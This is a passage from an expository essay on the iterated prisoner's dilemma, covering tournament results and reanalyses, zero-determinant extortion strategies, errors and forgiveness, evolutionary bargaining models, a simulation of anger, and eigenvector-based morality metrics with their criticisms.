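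Eleven of those 15 leaders had an advantage because a computer had tuned them by trial and error against strategies from the same library. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of how they would do against strategies outside it. It does show that tit-for-tat can be beaten, as do the results of other large tournaments. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a tournament of 176 strategies was run 50,000 times and tit-for-tat never won.

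Glynatsi and Knight (2020) varied the field much more widely in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*. They ran 45,686 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies, and in the standard ones tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking. They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Once this reached about 10%, strategies that mostly defect did best. A match then lasts ten rounds on average, which is long enough for cooperation to score better than defection against tit-for-tat or Grudger. But a random field presumably contains many strategies that punish defection less reliably, and a defector can score well against those. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), the later published version of this study, concludes that no strategy yet does well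 in all kinds of tournament.

Which program wins also depends on the tournament's format. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) kept the scores from Axelrod's first tournament but changed the rules for deciding the winner. (Amnon Rapoport is a different person from Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat.) They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the top scorer in each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of these tournaments. The original runner-up won 30%, and the program that had come sixth won 25%.

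The margins were tiny. The runner-up had scored 600 against tit-for-tat's 595. It would have produced those scores by cooperating for 198 rounds and then defecting twice, earning 5 points and then 1 while tit-for-tat earned 0 and then 1. The sixth-placed program had the same score against tit-for-tat. Both seem to have gained their edge by defecting at the end of a match whose length was known in advance, which Axelrod's second tournament made impossible. The eight programs he called nice won 99.7% of the rearranged tournaments. The reanalysis therefore gives us good reason to doubt that tit-for-tat was the best of the nice programs, but hardly any to doubt that being nice helped in that field.

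Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many matches they won, as a chess tournament would. Tit-for-tat came last with no wins, while the program with the most wins, 12, had come eleventh on points. This objection is weaker, because counting wins favours always defect, which never finishes a match behind its opponent, even when both players end up with almost nothing. Ruth and Dan want a clean flat, and neither gains by merely having a slightly less miserable month than the other.

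Their point about the payoffs is better. Axelrod used only one set of payoffs, and in a long series of simulations they cite, different payoffs produced different winners. If a single betrayal lost a player as much as a hundred rounds of cooperation could gain, a strategy that always opens by cooperating might be disastrous.

Entrants can also defeat the purpose of a tournament without breaking its rules. An anniversary tournament in 2004 let people submit several programs each. According to Glynatsi and Knight, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and worked together to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top places. Axelrod's lessons assume that each player pursues only its own score, but a player whose teammates raise its score does not need to be nice to anyone else.

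### Extortion

In 2012 Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson published a way to exploit an opponent without accomplices. They studied memory-one strategies, in which a player's chance of cooperating depends on what both players did in the last round. Press had written a program to search for the best such strategy and expected it to find something like generous tit-for-tat. The program crashed all thousand times he ran it, and Dyson worked out why.

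The players' long-run average scores depend on a determinant, a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. One column of this table contains only the first player's probabilities. She can choose them so that this column is a multiple of another one, which makes the determinant zero whatever the second player does. This forces a linear relation of her choosing between the two scores. Press and Dyson called strategies that do this "zero-determinant" strategies.

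For example, suppose Ruth plays as follows, with Axelrod's payoffs.

| What happened in the last round | Ruth's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Ruth cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Dan cooperated | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

In the long run, her average score will exceed 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as Dan's does. Dan does best by always cooperating, even though she takes most of the benefit. If he does, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. He then averages 21/11, or about 1.9 points, and she averages 41/11, or about 3.7, which is more than the 3 points she would get from mutual cooperation. If he always defects, they both end up with 1.

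Dan might refuse anyway, in the hope that Ruth will notice and offer him a better deal. Press thinks this is a sensible response to a person who can change her mind, but it just hurts Dan if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played against computers that used extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

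Extortion does less well in a population. If two players both use the strategy in the table, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, so both gains are zero. Extortioners therefore do well only while they are rare. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) tested 164 strategies in small simulated populations where higher scorers left more copies. Zero-determinant strategies were not especially effective once there were more than two players. This does not help Dan, who is dealing with a single flatmate rather than a population.

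### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Neither of Axelrod's tournaments included accidental moves. A single accident leaves two tit-for-tat players taking turns to defect, each averaging 2.5 points per round. If accidents keep happening, the players' average scores fall even lower.

Suppose each player has the same small probability of making the wrong move by mistake in each round. While both are cooperating, any mistake sends them into alternation, where one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, they return to mutual cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another mistake sends them back into alternation.

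So every second stretch of play is alternation, and the stretches between are equally likely to be mutual cooperation or mutual defection. All last equally long on average, since mistakes are equally likely in each. The players therefore alternate half the time, so each is the lone cooperator in a quarter of the rounds and the lone defector in another quarter. They both cooperate in a third quarter and both defect in the last. Their average score is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3, the same as if they had both chosen by tossing coins.

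This average does not depend on how rare mistakes are. If each player errs once in a hundred moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds, and if each errs once in a thousand, after about 500. Rarer mistakes only postpone the damage, though that may be enough in a short match.

Forgiving occasional defections restores most of the cooperation that tit-for-tat players lose through mistakes. We can calculate how much from a formula for reactive strategies in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026). Let *p* be the probability that a player cooperates after the other cooperates, and *q* the probability after the other defects, with mistakes included. When two players use the same strategy, each cooperates in a share *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*) of the rounds. For tit-for-tat with 1% mistakes, *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.01, so each player cooperates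 in half the rounds. If the players intend to forgive one defection in ten, *q* rises to 0.108 and they cooperate in about 92% of rounds.

Ruth could also try contrition. If she skips her turn by mistake and Dan skips his in return, she can accept this as fair and clean the following week instead of retaliating. Glynatsi and Knight attribute tit-for-tat's poor results when errors occur mainly to its lack of generosity and contrition.

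When Knight and colleagues replayed Axelrod's second tournament with 1% of moves flipped, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten, and the new winner cooperated less than the average player. They note that the test is not quite fair, because the entrants would have written different programs if they had expected mistakes. But people do make mistakes, so "be forgiving" needs to mean more than forgiving only after the other player has cooperated again, as tit-for-tat does.

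### Sharing a cake in an evolving population

Players in a tournament do not change their strategies when they lose. Evolutionary models let them change, so researchers can study how a population might come to follow a rule that nobody designed. Skyrms (1996) used this approach to study divide-the-cake, the game in which two people each demand 3, 5 or 7 slices out of ten. Equal shares are only one of its equilibria.

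Skyrms imagined a large population in which people meet at random and each has a fixed demand. The share of people making a given demand grows if that demand earns more than the population average, and shrinks if it earns less. This rule, called the replicator dynamics, could represent inheritance or people copying those who do well.

Suppose a third of the population demands 3, a third demands 5 and a third demands 7. People who demand 3 always get it. People who demand 5 get it unless they meet someone who demands 7, so they average 5 × 2/3, or 3.33. People who demand 7 get it only from those who demand 3, so they average 7 × 1/3, or 2.33. The overall average is 2.89. If each share grows in proportion to its earnings, about 35% of the next generation demand 3, 38% demand 5 and 27% demand 7. With fewer people demanding 7, it becomes safer to demand half, and eventually everyone does.

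Now suppose that 50% of the population starts out demanding 7 slices, 40% demand 3 and 10% demand 5. Those who demand 5 get 2.5 on average, less than the 3 that modest people get, so they gradually disappear. The population settles at 3/7 who demand 3 and 4/7 who demand 7. Both groups then average 3 slices, while anyone who demanded 5 would average 2.14. Everybody would be better off if the whole population shared equally, but a small group can't bring that about by demanding equal shares.

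Most starting points lead to equal division. Volkov adds that equal division is also likely when people deal only with their neighbours in a network. These results partly explain why equal shares are so common, and they are more informative than the list of equilibria alone. But "most starting points" means most of the mathematically possible ones, and nobody knows where real populations started. Volkov also accepts that a single model of this kind cannot explain why different cultures have different ideas of a fair division.

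Models of the prisoner's dilemma are even more sensitive to their assumptions. Wolfe and Plotkin describe earlier simulations in which players with reactive strategies imitated successful neighbours. The players usually ended up defecting unconditionally, though tit-for-tat occasionally allowed generous tit-for-tat to spread. When other modellers added random changes of strategy, the population kept swinging between cooperation and defection.

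In their own model, Wolfe and Plotkin replaced imitation with selfish learning. Each of 2,500 players repeatedly made the small change to its strategy that would most increase its score against the rest. When all the players learned at the same speed, they ended up defecting. When some learned faster, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, even though every player was still selfish. This happened because slow learners were still reciprocating after the fast ones had stopped forgiving. If a difference in learning speeds can decide whether cooperation survives, a modeller who wants to explain human cooperation has to know how people learned.

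### What the models leave unexplained

Even with the right assumptions about learning, it is unclear what such a model explains. Volkov sets out two versions of this objection. In the first, Justin D'Arms and Philip Kitcher complained that Skyrms and others pick out a strategy that looks fair, show that it spreads, and treat this as progress in explaining justice, without ever saying what they mean by "morality" or "justice".

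If the models explain only altruistic behaviour, in which one individual makes itself worse off to help another, they explain something that bees also do, and bees are presumably not moral. If they are meant to explain human morality, they leave out guilt, blame and people's special attitudes towards wrongdoers. D'Arms adds that the models make guilt look pointless, although real people do feel guilty about taking more than their share. A person in Skyrms's population who demands 7 slices gets nothing whenever the other person demands half, and noticing this loss should be enough to change her behaviour.

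A modeller can partly answer this by saying that guilt may be what leads people to demand half, while the payoffs explain why a population with that feeling does well. A biologist can similarly explain why birds migrate without describing how they navigate. But Skyrms's model doesn't contain guilt, so it can't show that guilt leads people to demand half. At most it explains the behaviour, and someone would still have to explain the feelings.

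J. McKenzie Alexander, who has built many such models, came to think the problem was more general. We can label one strategy "punish" and another "enforce a norm", but the labels don't change how the model works. It shows how people might come to act as if they were punishing, but doesn't give us what we wanted, "an account of why people really punish".

Volkov imagines a world of people who behave as we do without any of our motives. Each morning they recite a rule to punish anyone who shares unfairly, and another to stop sharing if those who have stopped are doing better. They follow these rules because they benefit from doing so. Their world has no morality in it, but an evolutionary model would describe it as well as it describes ours.

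### Volkov's reply

Volkov accepts that a modeller must say what morality is, and that morality has to involve motives as well as behaviour. He then looks for a serious theory of morality that a computer model can represent, and chooses emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. On a simple version, judging that genocide is wrong means having a negative emotion towards it, or at least being disposed to have one.

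Psychologists often define emotions by what they do. On this definition, events such as threats or unfair treatment set off anger, which inclines a person to do something about them. A person's own wrongdoing sets off guilt, which inclines them to make amends. A modeller can write such a pattern into a program, though not what the emotion feels like, and study whether the pattern spreads. This approach would explain morality by explaining each emotion separately.

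Volkov illustrates this with the model of anger whose effect on a would-be defector we saw in the flatmates' game. It has 200 players, some of whom can get angry, in a network where each has about six neighbours. They play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. When someone defects against an angry player, the angry player feels distress. If the angry player had cooperated, they may also punish the defector, which gives them satisfaction. The table shows the results when an angry player loses 1 point from distress, loses half a point by punishing and gains 2 points from satisfaction, and a punished defector loses 2 points.

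| What the exploited cooperator does | Payoff to the cooperator | Payoff to the defector |
|---|---|---|
| Does not get angry | 1 | 4 |
| Gets angry but does not punish | 0 | 4 |
| Gets angry and punishes | 1.5 | 2 |

In each round some players reconsider their moves. Ordinary players copy whichever move has been earning more in their neighbourhood. Players with anger do the same, but switch to defecting only if the gain exceeds their distress at defection. Fewer players reconsider their type, and they may gain or lose the capacity for anger depending on how well each type is doing among their neighbours.

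Volkov ran the simulation 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each. With the numbers in the table, he found stable mixtures of cooperators with and without the capacity for anger. When satisfaction was set at 1.5 points and distress at only 0.1, players capable of anger could survive as defectors.

This second result matters for Volkov's argument because one of these defectors may make the same moves as an ordinary defector while having a motive that the other lacks, and the model records this difference. Volkov therefore looks for morality in the motives that spread through the population, whatever moves they lead to. Alexander could still say that the whole program is only a set of rules for behaviour. Volkov agrees that anyone can read it that way, but replies that the part of the program that represents anger would then correspond to nothing in the world. He thinks this reading will become less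 natural as models become more realistic.

He thinks his sketch is a poor model of anger, partly because real anger also warns onlookers and depends on much more than one move. He admits that he has not checked whether the results hold for other choices of numbers. He also grants that a psychopath might learn to imitate the angry player's decisions, and that we can learn nothing from the model about how anger feels. He does not claim that emotionism is true. It has obvious counterexamples, such as the intense shame of tripping over in front of someone you fancy, which is not a moral matter. He leaves aside objections about whether the models fit what we know of the conditions in which morality evolved.

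The reply answers the complaint that modellers never say what they are explaining. It also shows that a model can distinguish a motive from the behaviour it produces, which counts against Alexander's claim if we define emotions by what they do. It should not satisfy anyone who thinks that real punishment requires a feeling of outrage or a belief that the offender deserves it. The model's anger also doesn't seem particularly moral. Players get angry only about injuries to themselves, and a dog that bites someone who kicks it fits the same description. The model would be closer to morality if players could also get angry on behalf of others.

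Another problem is that the angry player's 1.5 points include feelings, with 2 points added for satisfaction and 1 subtracted for distress. Without these feelings, a player who punishes would get half a point, less than the 1 point an ordinary victim gets. As Volkov describes the model, the full payoffs seem to decide which type spreads, so anger succeeds partly because he assumed that revenge is satisfying. This doesn't affect his main aim of showing that a model can represent a motive. But an evolutionary explanation of anger would have to show that angry people did better in food, safety or offspring, whether or not they enjoyed their revenge.

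### Why winning does not make a strategy right

Skyrms and the other modellers try to explain the moral rules that people have, and generally leave open whether people ought to have them. Readers easily miss this because the strategies have names like "fair" and "generous", and one mathematician named a class of strategies "good". Press remarks that some of his own strategies would then have to be evil, and warns that people once misused natural selection in the same way to justify racism and imperialism.

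A strategy's winning or spreading does not show that it is right. Tit-for-tat won in Axelrod's field of entrants and lost in others. If winning made a strategy right, what is right would depend on who else had entered, and Southampton's colluding programs would have been right when they won in 2004. In the 2018 population study by Knight and colleagues, the strategies that best resisted newcomers used a kind of secret handshake. One of them opens by cooperating and then defecting, then cooperates with players who open the same way and defects against nearly everyone else. This behaviour evolved, without anyone programming it, because it helped copies of the strategy take over the population. Most of us would think badly of people who behaved like that.

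Evolutionary models don't always lead to fair outcomes either. Volkov reports that when populations of Matthews and Lukes bargain over playing time in one version of Braithwaite's problem, the most likely result is that the Matthews stop playing. Many people would find this unjust. But if we accept equal shares of the cake as just because the model predicts them, we seem to have the same reason to accept that Matthew should never play.

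A moral rule may have to be able to survive among real people. The first defector could exploit everyone in a community that always cooperated, and perhaps nobody can have a duty to keep up a practice that is bound to collapse. Simulations can show what is likely to happen if people follow a rule, and most moral theories treat that as relevant. The calculation about mistakes, for instance, gives Ruth a reason to overlook an occasional missed turn, since otherwise one accident could leave both of them with dirty floors for months. But it is a reason only because a clean flat and a peaceful home are worth having, and she can't work out from the calculation whether she should put up with doing more than her share to get them.

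## Scoring players by whom they cooperate with

A simple count of cooperative moves treats tit-for-tat's retaliation like any other defection. A better score might also consider whom a player cooperates with and how those other players behave. But then we have to know who is good before we can score anyone.

### A circular definition

As a first attempt, Aaronson defined a moral person as someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. To apply this definition to Ruth, we need to know whether Dan is moral, which in turn depends on whether Ruth is.

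Web search has the same problem. In the 1990s the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg led a project at IBM called CLEVER, which looked for "hubs" and "authorities" among web pages. A hub links to many authorities, and an authority is linked to by many hubs. Google's founders used a similar idea in PageRank, where a page is important if other important pages link to it. Both definitions are circular, but a computer can still apply them. It starts by giving every page the same credit, then repeatedly passes credit along the links until the proportions stop changing.

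Aaronson's idea was to do the same with people. Everyone starts with one moral credit. In each round of updating, a player's new score is the sum of all the other players' credits, each multiplied by how often the player cooperated with the person holding them. Someone who always cooperates with a player holding 10 credits gets 10, and someone who cooperates half the time gets 5. Players therefore gain more by cooperating with people who have many credits, and those people have many because they cooperated with others who did.

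We can write this with a cooperation matrix *M*, a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of moves on which player *i* cooperated with player *j*. If *x*ⱼ stands for the credit of player *j*, the proportions have settled when another round of updating multiplies everyone's credit by the same number λ:

*M*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *M*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *M*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ = λ*x*ᵢ for every player *i*.

A list of credits with this property is called an eigenvector of the matrix, and λ is its eigenvalue. A matrix usually has several eigenvectors, and the moral scores come from the principal eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. Only the ratios between the credits matter, since doubling every credit gives another solution. A common choice is to scale the scores so that their squares add up to 1.

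Other people have used the same method for other circular notions. The textbook chapter *Keener's Method* describes how James Keener rated sports teams in 1993 by their results, taking into account the strength of their opponents. In 2003 three computer scientists at Stanford published EigenTrust, which finds trustworthy members of a file-sharing network. A reader told Aaronson that the philosopher Bradford Skow had defended circular definitions of desert in much the same way.

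### Four metrics and the views behind them

Singer-Clark (2014), in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players*, turned the idea into formulas for the IPD. Because people disagree about morality, he wanted several clearly defined functions that resemble views people hold. He did not claim that any of them was the right one.

| Metric | How to calculate it | The moral view |
|---|---|---|
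| Cooperation rate | Divide the player's cooperative moves by all its moves | Kindness counts equally, whoever receives it |
| Good-partner rating | Find the share of matches in which the player cooperated at least as often as its partner | Do at least as much for others as they do for you |
| Eigenjesus | Take the principal eigenvector of the cooperation matrix, with entries from 0 to 1 | Kindness never counts against you, and counts for more when good people receive it |
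| Eigenmoses | Do the same after rescaling the entries to run from −1 to 1 | Kindness to good people is right, and kindness to bad people is wrong |

The rescaling for eigenmoses turns a cooperation share of *c* into 2*c* − 1. A player who always cooperates with a partner has an entry of 1, one who cooperates half the time has 0, and one who never does has −1. This allows players to have negative scores. If Dan's score is negative and Ruth defects against him, her entry for him is also negative, so the product of the two is positive and raises her score.

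Aaronson illustrates the difference with a woman who marries an unrepentant armed robber, knowing what he is and having other options. Her love might be admirable because she loves him in spite of his crimes, or it might reward and enable them. Under eigenjesus, her kindness to him can't lower her score, though it raises it less than kindness to a better man would. Under eigenmoses, it lowers her score if his is negative. Both metrics reward you for being kind to a saint who is good to everyone except you, but Aaronson doubts that anyone is really obliged to grovel to someone who mistreats them.

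The good-partner rating ignores the size of any difference in how often two players cooperate, although it looks like a formula for fairness. A player who cooperates 199 times with a partner who cooperates 200 times fails the test, while a player who cooperates once with a partner who never does passes it. Two players who always defect also pass, since each cooperates as often as the other, so everyone in a population of only such players would have a perfect rating.

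Eigenmoses also has an arbitrary feature, which is that its zero lies at 50% cooperation. Someone who helps a good person 45% of the time loses credit for it, as if they had done harm, and nothing in the game justifies drawing the line between kindness and cruelty at half.

### From a matrix to scores

Axelrod is also the name of a free software library for running IPD tournaments. *An Open Framework for the Reproducible Study of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Knight et al., describes a version with 139 strategies. The library can calculate all four of Singer-Clark's metrics, and its guide *Calculate Morality Metrics* gives an example with four of the strategies we have already met. Each row of the cooperation matrix below shows how one player treated the others and a copy of itself.

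| | Towards always cooperate | Towards always defect | Towards tit-for-tat | Towards Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| **Grudger** | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

The entries of 0.005 are the opening moves of tit-for-tat and Grudger, one move in 200. The library calculates these scores from the matrix.

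| | Cooperation rate | Good-partner rating | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| **Always defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0.67 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| **Grudger** | 0.67 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The cooperation rate leaves out a player's games against itself, so tit-for-tat gets (1 + 0.005 + 1)/3, or 0.67. It loses about a third of the possible score because it stops cooperating with always defect, which would otherwise exploit it.

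Eigenjesus removes this penalty, as updating the credits by hand shows. Everyone starts with 1. After one round always cooperate has 4 credits, tit-for-tat and Grudger have 3.005 each, and always defect has none, because it cooperated with nobody. In the next round always cooperate gets 4 + 0 + 3.005 + 3.005 = 10.01. Tit-for-tat and Grudger get the same, because always defect has no credits left to give, so it no longer matters how anyone treated it. From then on each round triples all three scores, so the eigenvalue is 3. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the three scores are each 1/√3, or 0.58.

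In eigenmoses, always defect has a negative score instead of zero, so how the other players treat it affects their own scores. The next table uses the final scores to add up what always cooperate and tit-for-tat each get. The eigenvalue is 3.23.

| Source of credit | Its score | Always cooperate gets | Tit-for-tat gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Always defect | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0.37 |
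| Tit-for-tat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 1.20 | 1.94 |
| Total divided by 3.23 | | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Always cooperate ranks below tit-for-tat only because of how they treat always defect. Always cooperate loses 0.37 by cooperating with it, while tit-for-tat gains nearly as much by retaliating.

One reader of Aaronson's essay objected that punishing a wrongdoer makes nobody happier, except perhaps indirectly, if the wrongdoer learns from it. Always defect can't learn, so by that standard tit-for-tat deserves no credit for the 199 rounds in which it refused to cooperate. Eigenmoses gives it credit anyway, which makes sense only if we think bad people deserve bad treatment or that helping them is wrong in itself.

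None of the metrics distinguishes tit-for-tat from Grudger, because no player in this tournament defects and later cooperates. Someone who thinks forgiveness is a virtue would have to add such a player before the scores could reflect it.

Another reader, Philip White, thought that the method measured popularity. That is true of PageRank, where a page gains from the links it receives. In Singer-Clark's metrics, a player gains from the cooperation it gives, so Singer-Clark could fairly reply that White had the direction wrong. If we reverse the eigenjesus calculation in the example to credit players for the cooperation they receive, always defect rises from zero to about a third of what the others get, because it received cooperation from always cooperate in every round.

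### The rankings in Singer-Clark's tournament

Singer-Clark's own tournament had a more varied set of programs. According to Aaronson, it included tit-for-tat and several variations on it, some well-known older programs, and simple strategies such as always cooperating, always defecting and choosing at random. Each program played every other program once, in a match of uncertain length.

On eigenjesus, always cooperate came first and always defect last, with tit-for-tat somewhere in the middle and its more generous versions above it. The first and last places were inevitable. No eigenjesus score is negative, so a player can never lose by cooperating more, and nobody can beat a player who always cooperates. A player who never cooperates scores zero. These two places are therefore not evidence of whether the metric is good.

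Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, had the highest eigenmoses score. Tit-for-tat came sixth, always cooperate finished below the median, and always defect was again last. This time its last place wasn't guaranteed, because a player who defected against everyone with a positive score and cooperated with everyone with a negative one would have scored lower. Apparently no player in the tournament did that.

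Tit-for-two-tats probably did well because it overlooks single defections by mostly cooperative players, and so avoids long quarrels with them, but still refuses to cooperate with always defect. Many people would admire that combination. The results seem sensible, and Aaronson thought they accorded "pretty well with intuition", but that was his own intuition about one set of programs, and nobody had asked other people to rank them.

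The programs also had no way to follow either code, because each had information only about how its current partner had treated it. Someone living by eigenmoses would have to stop cooperating with a colleague who treated them well but mistreated everyone else. No program in the tournament could have identified such a partner.

### The majority and the minority

Aaronson supplied the best-known case against both metrics. Suppose that 98 players are always kind to one another and always cruel to the other 2, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2 are kind to each other and cruel to the 98. Both groups follow the same rule of being kind to their own members and cruel to everyone else.

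The two groups never cooperate with each other. If each player counts as cooperating with itself, the eigenjesus matrix therefore has a block of ones for the 98, another for the 2, and zeros everywhere else. After one round of updating, each member of the majority has 98 credits and each member of the minority has 2. After two rounds they have 9,604 and 4. The ratio grows 49-fold every round, so the minority's share approaches zero. The blocks have leading eigenvalues of 98 and 2, and the final scores come from the eigenvector for 98. Each member of the majority gets 1/√98, or about 0.10, and each member of the minority gets zero, the same as a player who never cooperated with anyone.

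The eigenmoses matrix has 1 wherever two players belong to the same group and −1 wherever they don't. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 100, and the corresponding scores are 0.1 for each member of the majority and −0.1 for each member of the minority. The equation holds equally well with the signs swapped, so the matrix determines that the two groups are opposites but not which of them is good.

We have to choose by convention which group counts as good. If everyone starts with one credit, the first round gives each member of the majority 98 − 2 = 96 and each member of the minority −96, and the signs stay that way in later rounds. So equal starting credits, though they sound neutral, make the larger group count as good here.

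The Ethical Spectacle (1995) describes a similar example of Robert Axelrod's, in which a majority and a minority each play tit-for-tat among themselves and always defect against the other group. The minority does much worse because its members mostly meet people who are hostile to them. With Axelrod's payoffs and our groups of 98 and 2, a member of the majority averages about 2.96 points a round and a member of the minority about 1.02. The metrics also give the minority the lower moral score.

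Some readers defended the verdict. One of them, AdamT, argued that the Dalai Lama, Jesus and Gandhi would agree with it, since being oppressed does not make it right to be cruel to one's oppressors. If the 2 are kind to everyone while the 98 go on persecuting them, the minority does score higher on both metrics. But the majority still scores 98% as high as the minority on eigenjesus and 96% as high on eigenmoses. Persecuting two harmless people barely lowers the majority's scores, because each persecutor has 98 cooperative relationships and only two cruel ones. So the defence might explain why a vengeful minority should score badly, but it does not explain why its persecutors should score so well.

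The same weakness lies behind a question that Aaronson raises early in his essay and sets aside, which is whether a surgeon's career of saving lives can outweigh the murder of one child. If we add up all of a person's dealings, a long enough career would outweigh it.

### Group size, discipline and copying

Peter Erwin, another of Aaronson's readers, thought the minority case was not a rare accident. He said that the metric measures something like the product of a group's solidarity and its size. This is exactly right for eigenjesus when the groups never cooperate with each other. If a group has *n* members who cooperate with one another on a share *c* of their moves, its eigenvalue is *n* × *c*. Forty players who always cooperate with one another have an eigenvalue of 40, and sixty who do so half the time have 30, so only the forty score above zero. Erwin concluded that, by this metric,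 disciplined armies would be among the most moral institutions, and Germany and the Soviet Union would have been in the right when they invaded Poland in 1939.

Aaronson answered that no system for aggregating preferences can cope with a society in which almost everyone's values have gone wrong. This may be a fair defence of his separate proposal for a democracy based on networks of trust, which he discussed in the same essay. It doesn't defend eigenmoses and eigenjesus, which use a record of who was kind to whom, not anybody's preferences. He later drew this distinction himself, and complained that many readers had taken him to mean that the majority is always right. They misunderstood his view, but in the case of the 98 and the 2, the size of the groups does decide the scores.

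To see this, suppose someone replaces each of the minority's two members with 50 copies, making 100 in all. Everyone still treats members of each group exactly as before. On eigenjesus, the leading eigenvalue now belongs to the former minority, and the 98 score zero. On eigenmoses, if everyone starts with one credit, the first-round total is now 98 − 100 = −2 for each of the 98 and 2 for each of the copies, so the group that was rated good is now rated evil, and vice versa.

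In a computer tournament, an entrant could make a bad program look good by submitting many copies that cooperate with one another. Two readers raised a related worry about the web, where someone can create thousands of empty pages that link to one another and so gain importance. One of them pointed out that democracies have some protection against this, because it is usually clear what counts as one person and it is expensive to make new ones. A moral score for programs lacks this protection because programs are easy to copy.

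One suggestion was to sort the players into groups first and then judge how each group treats the others. The 98 and the 2 would then count as two players who always defect against each other, and neither would score better, which seems fairer. Aaronson noted that eigenvectors other than the principal one can help to find such groups. In eigenjesus, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 picks out the minority. But when a single murderer is at odds with a whole town, grouping the players this way puts him in his own group and gives him the same score as the town.

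### When there is only one answer

Aaronson's reply to the charge of circularity depends on only one set of scores fitting the definition. For eigenjesus, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees this if no entry in the matrix is negative and a chain of cooperation leads from every player to every other. In such a chain, the first player sometimes cooperates with the second, the second with a third, and so on. Under these conditions, only one eigenvector has all its scores positive, apart from changes of scale, and it belongs to the largest eigenvalue. The same theorem justifies a similar score in NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks.

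The 98 and the 2 don't meet this condition, since no chain crosses from one group to the other. There is still a single answer, because 98 is larger than 2. With 98 players on each side, however, we could give everyone in one group any score and everyone in the other group any other score, and the equation would still hold. A little cooperation between the groups would restore a single answer, in which both groups have equal scores. A small minority would still score low. If the 98 and the 2 cooperated with each other on 1% of their moves, the theorem would apply, but each member of the minority would get about 1% of what a member of the majority gets.

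Even when only one answer exists, repeated updating may not reach it. Suppose Ruth and Dan always cooperate with each other, and we ignore how they treat themselves. If Ruth starts with 2 credits and Dan with 1, they swap credits in every round. For the scores to settle from any starting point, the matrix must also be "aperiodic", which rules out such cycles. Counting everyone as cooperating with themselves is enough to meet this condition.

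The theorem doesn't cover eigenmoses, because its matrix has negative entries. As a result, we have to choose the sign of the scores and, worse, repeated updating may never settle. Suppose we add three players that always defect to the library's four, and everyone starts with one credit. Always cooperate then has 7 credits after one round of updating, about −23 after two, 134 after three and −499 after four. The signs keep flipping because the eigenvalue furthest from zero is now negative, at −4.52. The circular definition doesn't specify which eigenvalue to use, so we have to choose that too. The largest positive one, 3.52, gives sensible scores of 0.64 for Tit-for-tat and Grudger, 0.20 for always cooperate and −0.20 for the defectors.

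### Who started it

Aaronson thought the most glaring problem with the metrics was that they ignore time. The computer scientist Luca Trevisan had pointed out in the comments that they can't distinguish an oppressed minority from a crime syndicate of the same size. In both cases, the members are loyal to one another, and they and everyone else are hostile to each other. The matrix is the same even though only the syndicate earned that hostility. Trevisan also gave a simpler example, in which a man gropes a woman and she punches him for it. Each has been nasty to the other once, but they should not have the same score.

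Such a case is easy to build in the IPD. If tit-for-tat plays 200 rounds against a player who defects first and then copies the other's last move, tit-for-tat cooperates in the odd rounds and its partner in the even ones. Each cooperates exactly 100 times, so their entries for this match are equal and both count as good partners. But the partner started the defections, and tit-for-tat would have cooperated in all 200 rounds with a partner that never defected first.

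The matrix can't distinguish accidental from deliberate defection either. Molnar and colleagues object that Singer-Clark's approach leaves out noise and error. As we saw, mistakes on 1% of moves halve the cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, so their entry for each other falls to 0 on the eigenmoses scale. For a pair that forgives one defection in ten, the entry is about 0.84. Perhaps the more forgiving pair deserves a better score, but not because the tit-for-tat players meant to harm each other.

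Aaronson proposed redefining a moral agent as one that starts defecting only against those it has good reason to think immoral. The definition therefore takes account of when an agent defects and what it knows. Shunning a stranger for his looks counts against you even if he turns out to be a crook. Aaronson left open when you must forgive someone who has reformed, and whether defecting against a wrongdoer is required or only allowed.

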